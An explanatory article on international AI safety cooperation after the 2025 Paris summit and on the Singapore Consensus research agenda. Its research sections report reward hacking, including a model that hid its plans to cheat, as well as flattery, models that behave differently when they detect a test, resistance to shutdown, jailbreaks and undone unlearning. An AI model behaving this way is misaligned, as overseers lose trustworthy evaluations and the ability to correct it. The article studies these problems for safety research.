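# The Singapore Consensus and International AI Safety Cooperation after the 2025 Paris Summit

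## What critics said the Paris summit left undone

Since 2023, heads of government and ministers have met about once a year at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The first two, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, dealt mainly with the dangers of the most advanced systems. The third, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, turned to investment, access and AI in the public interest. Many people who had welcomed the first two summits complained that governments had let the work on risk lapse. Others tried to continue that work elsewhere. In April 2025, researchers met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical safety research. Government testing bodies kept working together, Chinese and Western experts kept talking, and various groups pressed states and companies for firmer commitments.

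Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does. General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks, or developers can adapt it to do them. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, even if it has since been renamed. Britain launched the first one around the time of the Bletchley summit, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it would build the state's capacity for safety testing and research. Such institutes were meant to inform policy, and they do not regulate.

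### Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in frontier models, through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each write policies in response, including better tools for safety testing. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to keep meeting at further "AI Safety Summits".

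The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. It was published as the International AI Safety Report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 made some of this more specific. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces three government texts. In the first two, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed the new safety institutes and stated an ambition to link them in an international network, which the institutes formed that November. The leaders suggested that the network might share information about models, monitor incidents, and exchange or jointly build evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

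In the third text, ministers from 27 countries and the EU addressed risk thresholds, the levels of measured risk or capability at which a developer or government must act. The ministers planned to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their examples included a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. China joined the discussions in Seoul, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

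Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

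So there were two pieces of homework due in Paris: frameworks from the companies and threshold proposals from the governments.

### What Paris agreed, and who stayed out

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saw the summit as a major shift in AI governance from risk and safety to opportunity and national interest.

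The closing document, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, supports this. The signatories' six priorities, in the text published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, were wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The main concrete result was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, to support digital public goods and help countries with data, computing power, auditing and skills. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, anticipated a network of observatories on the job market, and reaffirmed plans for a UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

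The summit statement contains one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency. The words "frontier", "catastrophic" and "threshold" do not appear in the statement.

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Of the 28 countries that had backed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, and Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* lists the other four as Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. Bletchley remains the only one of the three summits to produce a text that both the United States and China supported. At Seoul, the United States backed the text but China did not.

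The British government briefly gave its reasons for not signing at the time and repeated them in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The minister, Twycross (2025), wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

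Washington gave no specific reason for its refusal. The closest thing to one is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025). He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. He did want international rules, but only ones that fostered the technology. Britain wanted more on security, while the United States, if the speech is a fair guide, wanted less regulation. It is hard to see what single text would have satisfied both.

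### The criticism and the reply

As the summit closed, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote, "At the next international summit, we should not repeat this missed opportunity." He wanted the next agenda to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effect on work. Among the security risks he included loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

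Bengio wrote on X that the evidence already showed major risks on a time scale that should worry world leaders. "The summit missed this opportunity," he wrote in the post, which appears in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. He was reacting to a draft that had leaked the week before, but the final text was the same.

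Critics with no particular interest in frontier AI also found the statement vague. In *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute said it was weak on harms that people already suffer, and Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

Defenders of Paris replied that the earlier summits had been chasing the wrong risks. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for the French president, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A commentator in Tech Policy Press called them far-fetched and complained that Seoul had shut out almost every other concern. For this commentator, the missed opportunity was Washington and London's failure to seal the change by signing. Writing in *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics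 in AI also saw "a welcome shift", although they too thought the summit had missed a chance for global governance. The charge against Seoul is overstated, since the leaders there named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals and the ministers gave each its own section. The broader argument about priorities is serious, and someone who accepts it has no reason to mind that the thresholds never arrived, but it does not change the fact that they are missing.

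### No new agreement, or a weaker old one

Critics often complained both that the Paris summit had produced no new agreement on frontier risk and that it had damaged existing agreements.

The first criticism is clearly right, as the text of the statement confirms. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI made it in Transformer's *Leaked*, the article that published the draft, describing "a wasted opportunity to build upon" Bletchley and Seoul.

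Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the statement "a step backwards" for international and technical collaboration and said its weakness had led countries not to sign. Britain's explanation for not signing fits that account, but Vance's speech does not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, writing "It's over" about the series of summits, each building on the last, that Bletchley had promised.

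The earlier agreements formally survived Paris. The summit's signatories commended the previous summits, and no government withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration. Companies kept their Seoul commitments fairly well. Wildeford credits Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI with new frameworks in the run-up to Paris, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories on 7 February 2025. Mistral, France's national champion, had promised a framework but published none. The serious damage was on the governments' side. Their deadline for proposing thresholds passed without any proposals, and the meetings they had agreed to hold as safety summits now had a different name and purpose. The ministers had spoken only of an "ambition", however, so strictly speaking they broke no promise.

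The difference matters for judging what came later. Scientists can write a research agenda if governments never wrote one, but nobody else can set a threshold that governments meant to set and then dropped.

### Six missing functions

Critics' complaints about frontier AI concern six things they wanted from the summit process and did not get. Some of these complaints are better supported than others, and in a few cases the critics asked for something narrower than the heading.

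1. A shared account of the risks. Wildeford thought that this was the main job of such summits, to let countries "get on the same page about the promises and perils", and that Paris had not attempted it. The account itself existed. The International AI Safety Report ran to 298 pages, had about 100 expert authors and enjoyed the backing of some 30 countries, France included. But the organisers left it to a side event, and the signatories did not mention it. What was missing was any sign that governments accepted its findings.

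2. A common research agenda. This has the thinnest support of the six. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical AI research, and Tegmark's "step backwards" referred partly to technical collaboration. Neither asked for an agreed list of research problems. It is a reasonable reading of what they wanted, and no more than that.

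3. Common tests of models. Bradley found nothing concrete on government testing either. Amodei wanted governments to help measure the dangers of frontier models, from cyberattacks and weapons to autonomous behaviour, with outside evaluators taking part. He had in mind each government and the developers in its own country. The idea that the tests should be common to several countries comes from Seoul, where ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines.

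4. Follow-up of the Seoul commitments. Transformer's complaint was that the Paris text dropped the thresholds entirely. Wildeford added that company frameworks were still short on detail: when a model would count as dangerous, how the company would notice, and what it would do then. He drew a lesson from Mistral, too, which was that voluntary commitments work only if someone cares enough to shame a company that ignores them. Amodei wanted governments to go beyond shame and enforce transparency about the plans. There are really two tests here, one for the companies' thresholds and one for the governments' own.

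5. Agreement among governments that includes the United States and China. Transformer faulted France for not helping to broker agreements between the two, which it considered desperately needed. Critics were not united on this. Amodei's first demand was that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and that sits awkwardly with a bargain with Beijing. Still, this is the one function that an earlier summit had performed, if only to the extent of a common statement of concern.

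6. A process that continues from one summit to the next. Transformer objected that the statement contained no roadmap for taking up the earlier commitments later, and Mowshowitz mourned the series of summits itself. Neither called for a permanent body. They wanted someone to be responsible, after the leaders had gone home, for what the leaders had said they would do. The safety institutes already had their network by then, but it was a network of testers and researchers, and it had no power to hold governments to a deadline. India was to host the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and Wildeford expected that it would by default repeat the mistakes of Paris.

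## How the Singapore Consensus was made and what kind of agreement it is

Singapore's government held a one-day conference, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit and before the next summit in New Delhi. More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials attended. The conference led to the Singapore Consensus, and a second edition of the document followed in July 2026. The word "consensus" implies more than a list of research priorities, so this section explains how the organisers arrived at it.

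### Why Singapore played host

Max Tegmark, who helped plan the conference, presented it as a reply to the Paris summit. He told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that the summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore had been clever to show that they do agree.

The hosts said less about Paris. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025), the minister for digital development, mentioned the summit only as the place where the International AI Safety Report had appeared. Her explanation for the date was more practical. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, was bringing some 8,500 people to the city, and the government had organised a week of AI events around it. Singapore had also held an earlier conference in December 2023, where participants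 drew up 12 questions about the future of AI. It would probably have held a similar meeting in 2025 whatever happened in Paris.

Singapore had an advantage as a host that few other governments shared, because it had dealt with both the United States and China on AI policy. Teo told the participants that Singapore had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and that AI safety had been on the agenda of its digital policy talks with China the year before.

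Singapore also acted out of self-interest. A year later, Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete by being a place where people could trust the technology. She also worried about relying on foreign systems that a small country does not control and cannot fully inspect, and proposed that smaller countries respond by shaping international norms together. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a discussion in which the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe made a similar point, citing the Consensus as a useful contribution from countries where frontier AI does not originate.

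In the autumn of 2026 Singapore began asking more of other governments. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. On 28 October the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Unlike the Consensus, these were requests from one government to others.

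### From draft to publication

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, organised the 2025 conference with support from Teo's ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. Eight academics planned it: Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Tegmark of MIT, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

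The Singapore Consensus describes how it was written (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The committee first wrote a consultation draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's safety institute and the American standards agency NIST. It then sent the draft to everyone due to attend. Participants from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April, and the writers revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for IMDA.

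Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) appeared on 8 May, twelve days after the conference, which is very quick for a document with more than 100 contributors. Participants could object, reword and add material, but the committee had settled most of the structure beforehand.

Singapore announced a second exchange at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) date the meeting to 18 and 19 May, though IMDA's events page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, lists the 17th as the start. They again count more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The writers based their draft on the 2025 edition, the International AI Safety Report and newer research agendas. They sent it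 to the committee and all the participants, revised it over several rounds and published it in July. They had roughly two months, compared with less than two weeks for the 2025 edition. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, using information from developers about their own practices.

All eight planners stayed on for 2026, and six people joined them on what was now called a steering committee. The original eight had all been listed under universities or research institutes. The newcomers included Lee Wan Sie, an IMDA official; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers; and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Concordia AI also supplied one of the three lead writers and shared the secretariat with IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's campaign group.

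Campaigners' involvement does not discredit the text, since over 100 people had the chance to object to it. But anyone citing it should know that the drafters had views about what the conference ought to find.

### What the participants agreed to

The Singapore Consensus synthesises points on which its writers found broad agreement among invited experts, who took part in a personal capacity. Song and colleagues state that contributors' views are their own and "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations". The 2026 list of contributors does not seem to include that statement, but the organisers ran the second process in much the same way, and nothing in it suggests that contributors had started speaking for their employers.

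The participants did not vote, and the published accounts of the process give no minimum level of support for including an item, no tally and no list of dissents. Readers therefore cannot tell whether nearly everyone supported a given priority or only a comfortable majority did.

Contributors in Singapore commented on a draft of the Consensus that kept changing, and others decided what to do with their comments. The paper is therefore not a joint statement like an open letter, whose signatories endorse a fixed text and can fairly be held to its wording.

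Government declarations such as those from Bletchley and Paris have no legal force, but officials negotiate the wording and their governments have to answer for it. No government negotiated the Consensus. The closest thing to official recognition came from a roundtable of governments at a technology conference in Singapore. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* records that participants saw exchanges of this kind as "a vital channel for global dialogue", but this did not amount to adopting the Consensus's agenda.

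Of all the kinds of agreement, the Consensus least resembles a binding commitment, which would need parties, duties and some consequence for breaking them. Even the voluntary promises made in Seoul committed named companies to publish something by a certain date. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call their work "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document" and hope that it will inform funding and cooperation. IMDA officials, writing for the OECD in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, describe the text as a "living document" that will change with the technology.

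The agreement is also fairly modest, because the experts agreed only that certain problems deserve research. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI within a few years and someone who thinks this very unlikely can both accept that the risk needs studying. A hundred people will agree to a long list much more easily than to a short one, and the 2025 Singapore Consensus tried to include everyone's terms and topics. It also didn't claim that its own definitions were the best ones, which made agreement easier.

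So Tegmark's "yes, there is an agreement" needs some qualification. The organisers chose whom to invite to what was a safety conference, and most of the participants already worked on the subject. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers aimed to "demonstrate substantial consensus", which is different from finding out whether there was any. The exercise is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, or of how dangerous the participants think AI is. It still means something that employees of competing companies and researchers from competing countries accepted the same outline of the field.

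### When an institute's employee is a contributor

Three employees of Britain's AI safety institute contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025. The conference website lists two of them as "Contributor" alongside their official titles. Freya Hempleman is "International Lead" in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report (Singapore Conference on AI, *Freya HEMPLEMAN*, 2025), and Tammy Masterson is "Head of Best Practices" (Singapore Conference on AI, *Tammy MASTERSON*, 2025). The British government had refused to sign the Paris statement that February, which raises the question of whether it had now agreed to something in Singapore.

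Nobody asked the British government to approve the text, and the disclaimer covers its employees like everyone else. The institute presumably let staff with relevant jobs take part under their titles, which it is unlikely to have done if it had found the project objectionable. This suggests interest and perhaps goodwill, but we can't infer from it whether the institute will pay for any of the research or change how it tests models. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which had two employees on the 2025 list.

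The label also does not prove that a contributor accepts every item. Academics cite the 2025 text as Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. That byline omits some contributors, including Jeff Alstott of the research organisation RAND and David Dalrymple of Britain's research funding agency ARIA, so a contributor was not necessarily an author.

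Some people are harder to regard as taking part in a personal capacity than others. Lee Wan Sie helped steer the 2026 edition while her agency organised the meeting and helped run the secretariat, so it would be odd to treat her as a private individual. Employees of Chinese state bodies probably needed permission to attend. In such cases, we can infer a little more about the employer's attitude from the person's name being listed, but the listing still doesn't commit the employer to anything.

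### Who took part

The following counts cover the contributors named in the two editions, including committee members, writers and secretariat, grouped by the institutions they gave.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People named | about 110 | about 120 |
| Committee members by country | US 3, China 2, Canada 2, Singapore 1 | China 5, US 4, Singapore 3, Canada 2 |
| People from Chinese institutions | 15 | 22 |
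| Employees of Chinese companies | 0 | 5 |
| Employees of Western frontier developers | 11 | 6 |
| Employees of AI safety institutes, including the EU AI Office | 10 | 5 |
| US federal officials | 0 | 0 |

American institutions supplied the largest group in 2025, roughly 40 people, followed by Singapore with about 20. But neither list shows a US federal official among the contributors whose employers it gives. The only American official in 2025 worked for New York City's technology office. Davies reported that "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States, had attended, but the organisers' figure refers to the countries participants came from, not to governments taking part. The draft did use NIST's research agenda as a source, which was about as close as the federal government came to taking part.

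The Chinese contingent changed more in makeup than in size. In 2025 its members came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and two AI research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and none came from companies. In 2026 it included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the smaller firm RealAI. Two others came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, and five from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. One of those five, Zhou Bowen, sat on the steering committee, where Chinese members now outnumbered Americans.

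Western developers sent fewer people in 2026. Google DeepMind went from four contributors to one. xAI had none, because Dan Hendrycks, its only contributor in 2025, now listed the Center for AI Safety as his affiliation. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU AI Office were still represented, but together they had half as many contributors as before. These numbers are small enough that a few cancelled trips could explain the drop. If it does reflect a trend, the exchange was becoming more useful for Western researchers who wanted to meet Chinese industry, but less useful for reaching the government bodies that test models.

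Several important AI developers appear in neither list. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, three leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon and France's Mistral are also missing from both lists. Few institutions from Africa or Latin America are represented. India had no contributors in 2025, but an official from its technology ministry contributed in 2026, after the New Delhi summit, as did someone from the UN Development Programme.

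### The International AI Safety Report after Paris

The report the Singapore drafters started from had a stronger claim to government support, because governments had asked for it at Bletchley. Work on it also continued after the change of direction in Paris. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gave a short update on what models could do, and in November Bengio and colleagues issued another on technical safeguards. The second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. Britain's safety institute and Mila still provided the secretariat.

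The second International AI Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first report covered, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. This narrower scope is closer to what critics of the Paris summit had wanted governments to discuss. The International AI Safety Reports summarise the evidence, while the Singapore Consensus series proposes what to study next.

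The Consensus and the report are not independent, though. When they agree, it is partly because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs the report and sat on both Singapore committees. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first report and a writer of both editions of the Consensus, and Stephen Casper has written for all four publications.

Government backing for the *International AI Safety Report* fell by one country between its first and second editions. The advisory panel for the first (Bengio, 2025) had nominees from 30 countries and from the UN, the EU and the OECD, a total of 33. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries and the same three organisations, a total of 32. Published figures suggest a larger fall because Song and colleagues (2025) include the three organisations in their count of 33 governments, while the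 2026 edition of the Consensus counts only "29 national governments".

The United States was the only country that left, declining to back the second report. The British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department as of 4 July 2025, five months after Vance's speech in Paris. Both updates that autumn still gave the number of countries as 30. If that was accurate, the United States dropped out between November and February. China, India, France and Britain all stayed. The loss of this one country matters because most of the companies that build frontier AI are based there.

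Backing was also a limited commitment. A government nominated someone to the panel, which "provided technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues in the second report. The nominee did not have to be an official. China chose an academic for the first report and Japan an executive at Sony. Both reports carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported them. According to the British list, however, panel members will promote the findings in their own countries, which nobody expected of contributors in Singapore.

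Some ministers went further and wrote forewords. In the second report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature", which is close to what the scientists had found. But a foreword is weak evidence of what a government will do. The first report's foreword, by Britain's technology secretary and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, included the line "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety". Weeks later, France's own summit left the report out of its closing statement.

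## The research agenda and how it changed in 2026

The 2025 Singapore Consensus divides technical AI safety research into three areas: assessing how dangerous AI systems are, building systems that behave as intended, and overseeing systems once people use them. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, on how society can cope when those efforts fail. It also came with a companion report on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Critics of the Paris summit had called for a common research agenda less clearly than for other measures, but it was the one that a meeting of researchers was best placed to supply.

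### Assessing risk

The first area covers how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. Developers and regulators already act on such assessments. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, it may have crossed a risk threshold, and its developer may have to add safeguards or hold it back. But Song and colleagues describe the measurements behind these decisions as imprecise and hard to repeat.

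Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score models, are part of the problem. They are simpler than the situations in which people use models, so a good score may not carry over to real use. The score may also reflect skill at taking tests. Researchers have no agreed way to measure abstract concepts such as deception, and when they tried to measure the values of AI systems, simple features of the experiment greatly changed the results.

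Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting the model to use it. Showing that a model lacks one is much harder, because testers may not have asked in the right way. One system gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release.

Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, come closer to what a regulator wants to know. Some developers have used them to test whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. Song and colleagues suggest starting with small controlled trials and gradually expanding them, as drug researchers do.

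These methods are less useful for harms that have not yet happened. Governments may waste effort on unnecessary measures if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait for proof. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation deal with this by tracing the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimating how probable they are, which AI developers seldom do. Loss of control is the hardest case because some experts think it implausible in the next several years and others think it likely, a disagreement that better tests of today's models would only partly settle.

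Outside auditors have a different problem, because they need enough access to examine a model thoroughly, while its developer wants to protect it from theft. Ideally, auditors could test the model without handling its parameters or revealing to the developer exactly which tests they ran. Engineers know such arrangements are possible, but someone still has to build them and decide how much access each kind of test requires.

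### Building trustworthy systems

The second area follows the usual order of work in safety engineering, in which engineers specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.

Specification is difficult because a system may pursue what its developers wrote down and miss what they meant. A chatbot trained to give answers people like can learn to flatter them. Sometimes a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case Song and colleagues cite, a model passed programming tests without solving the problems. When its developers trained it to avoid plans to cheat, it learned to hide them.

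An AI system that perfectly obeyed one person would still face problems, because people change their minds and contradict themselves. Disagreement between people is a harder problem, which Song and colleagues call "fundamentally unsolvable", although voting and similar procedures give people an accepted way to live with it. Knowledge that can be used for good or harm is another problem. The same laboratory method may help someone develop a medicine or a weapon, and a user can split a harmful project into requests that look harmless.

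Design begins with the training data. Developers take most of it from the web, in too many languages and too large a quantity for anyone to check by hand. They later train the model on hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them, but users keep finding new inputs that it fails to resist.

Another approach is to give systems less capability than developers could. Song and colleagues argue that risk generally rises with autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a system with all three is the hardest to control. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable at that one task but has no autonomy. Researchers could look for ways to leave out whichever properties a task does not require. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that the resulting systems are not always reliable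 or competitive.

Verification methods range from attacking a system to see what breaks to proving mathematically that it meets its specification. A proof gives certainty if its assumptions hold. Researchers can prove properties of pieces of software, but as of July 2026 nobody could give strong assurances of this kind about how a frontier model would behave. In 2025, The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* described these approaches as still in their early stages.

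Researchers can also study a model's internal workings (interpretability) or read the reasoning it writes before answering. The written reasoning is easier to follow but does not always show how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may give a logical argument for a choice it actually based on a hint in the question.

### Monitoring and intervening after release

The third area covers ways to detect and stop problems, since some faults will appear only in use, however carefully developers build a system. Many of the tools, such as filters on a chatbot's answers, logs of its actions, and alarms for unusual activity, come from cybersecurity and content moderation. But a company that watches for malicious users may block researchers who are looking for flaws, and determined users can disguise what they are doing.

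An off-switch can be hard to build because a system may run on many machines at once. It may also be doing something critical, such as driving, that another system has to take over safely.

Song and colleagues treat systems that might resist control as a separate and harder problem. They cite Ashby's law from cybernetics, which holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls. Human supervisors also think slowly by comparison, and their attention wanders. One line of research, scalable oversight, looks for ways weaker systems could supervise stronger ones, for example by having two capable systems argue opposite sides, but it might not work with systems that surpass people at everything. Another line of research concerns corrigibility, meaning that a system lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down. Corrigibility is hard to guarantee in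 theory, because a system with a goal may have a reason to interfere with such attempts.

In the 2025 version, this area also included tools for tracking AI across society, such as watermarks that identify text or images as AI-generated and methods for tracing a model to its origin. People can remove watermarks, but Song and colleagues compare them to fingerprints, which help police even though criminals can avoid leaving them.

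### Defence in depth

Both editions organise the research as defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead straight to harm. If careful selection of training data does not keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability, tests may detect it, and if the tests miss it, a monitor may catch the misuse. The approach works best when safeguards fail for different reasons, because a second filter adds little if the same trick fools both.

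The areas overlap, as Song and colleagues illustrate with an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If "the system" means only the language model, the filter is outside it and is a form of control, the third area. If the system includes the filter, the filter is part of the design, which is the second area. (Their caption numbers these as areas 2 and 1, which looks like a slip, since area 1 is risk assessment.) The filter has to be tested in either case.

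The Frontier Model Forum's classification avoids the ambiguity. Model-level safeguards change the model's parameters, system-level safeguards monitor or restrict its inputs and outputs, and societal-level safeguards operate further from the model. Under this classification, the filter is always a system-level safeguard. The distinction matters when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

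### What changed in 2026

In the 2025 edition, societal resilience took up one paragraph at the end of the material on control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had increased, which in their view showed that preventing harm was not enough. They moved watermarks and tracing tools there from control. The new area also has much more on preparing for attacks and recovering from them, helping the public recognise scams and propaganda, and developing rules and institutions for an economy in which AI agents deal with each other. It also covers models that companies use internally before anyone outside has seen them.

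The growth in misuse had several sources. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, estimated that the number of photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is probably so large because the starting number was very low, but UNICEF also found that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had reported in the past year that someone had made sexual deepfakes of them. In cybersecurity, new models helped people find over 1,000 per cent more vulnerabilities in some critical software, which helps defenders as well as attackers. Several developers said that they could no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping someone make biological weapons. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

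Open-weight models received more attention because they had come close to the best closed models. Bengio and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the capability. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to restore whatever the developer removed.

The most encouraging evidence on this problem comes from filtering training data. In one experiment, a model trained without text related to biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models protected after training. Making a finished model "unlearn" something has gone less well. In 2025 Song and colleagues reported that a few dozen steps of retraining could often undo such protections. A year later the best methods withstood several hundred steps, which is still weak protection, though the figures come from different studies and may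 not be comparable.

A third priority was developing tests that models cannot distinguish from real use. Much of the 2025 discussion of testing concerned flaws in the tests. By 2026 testers also had to worry that a model would behave better because it had detected a test. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not reliably show how well aligned the model was. Researchers might make tests more realistic, watch for suspicious behaviour during them, or obtain deeper access to the model. The problem weakens the whole agenda because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

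Developers had also begun to use AI to supervise other AI inside their companies, including in safety evaluations. If the supervising system is unreliable, the people in charge may not notice. Bengio and colleagues therefore want research on how to check supervising systems and measure how far companies have automated AI research.

In 2025 Song and colleagues thought that interpretability offered a unique view into how a model thinks, but the 2026 version says it is unclear how much practical value it has over simpler methods. It also warns that scalable oversight could do harm if developers use it to justify building systems that people cannot reliably supervise. Corrigibility and the science of measurement no longer have their own sections, and the 2026 version does not explain why. The agenda seems to have moved from theories about future systems towards the incidents of the previous year.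 That is understandable, but theory takes a long time to develop, so the lack of it may cause problems later.

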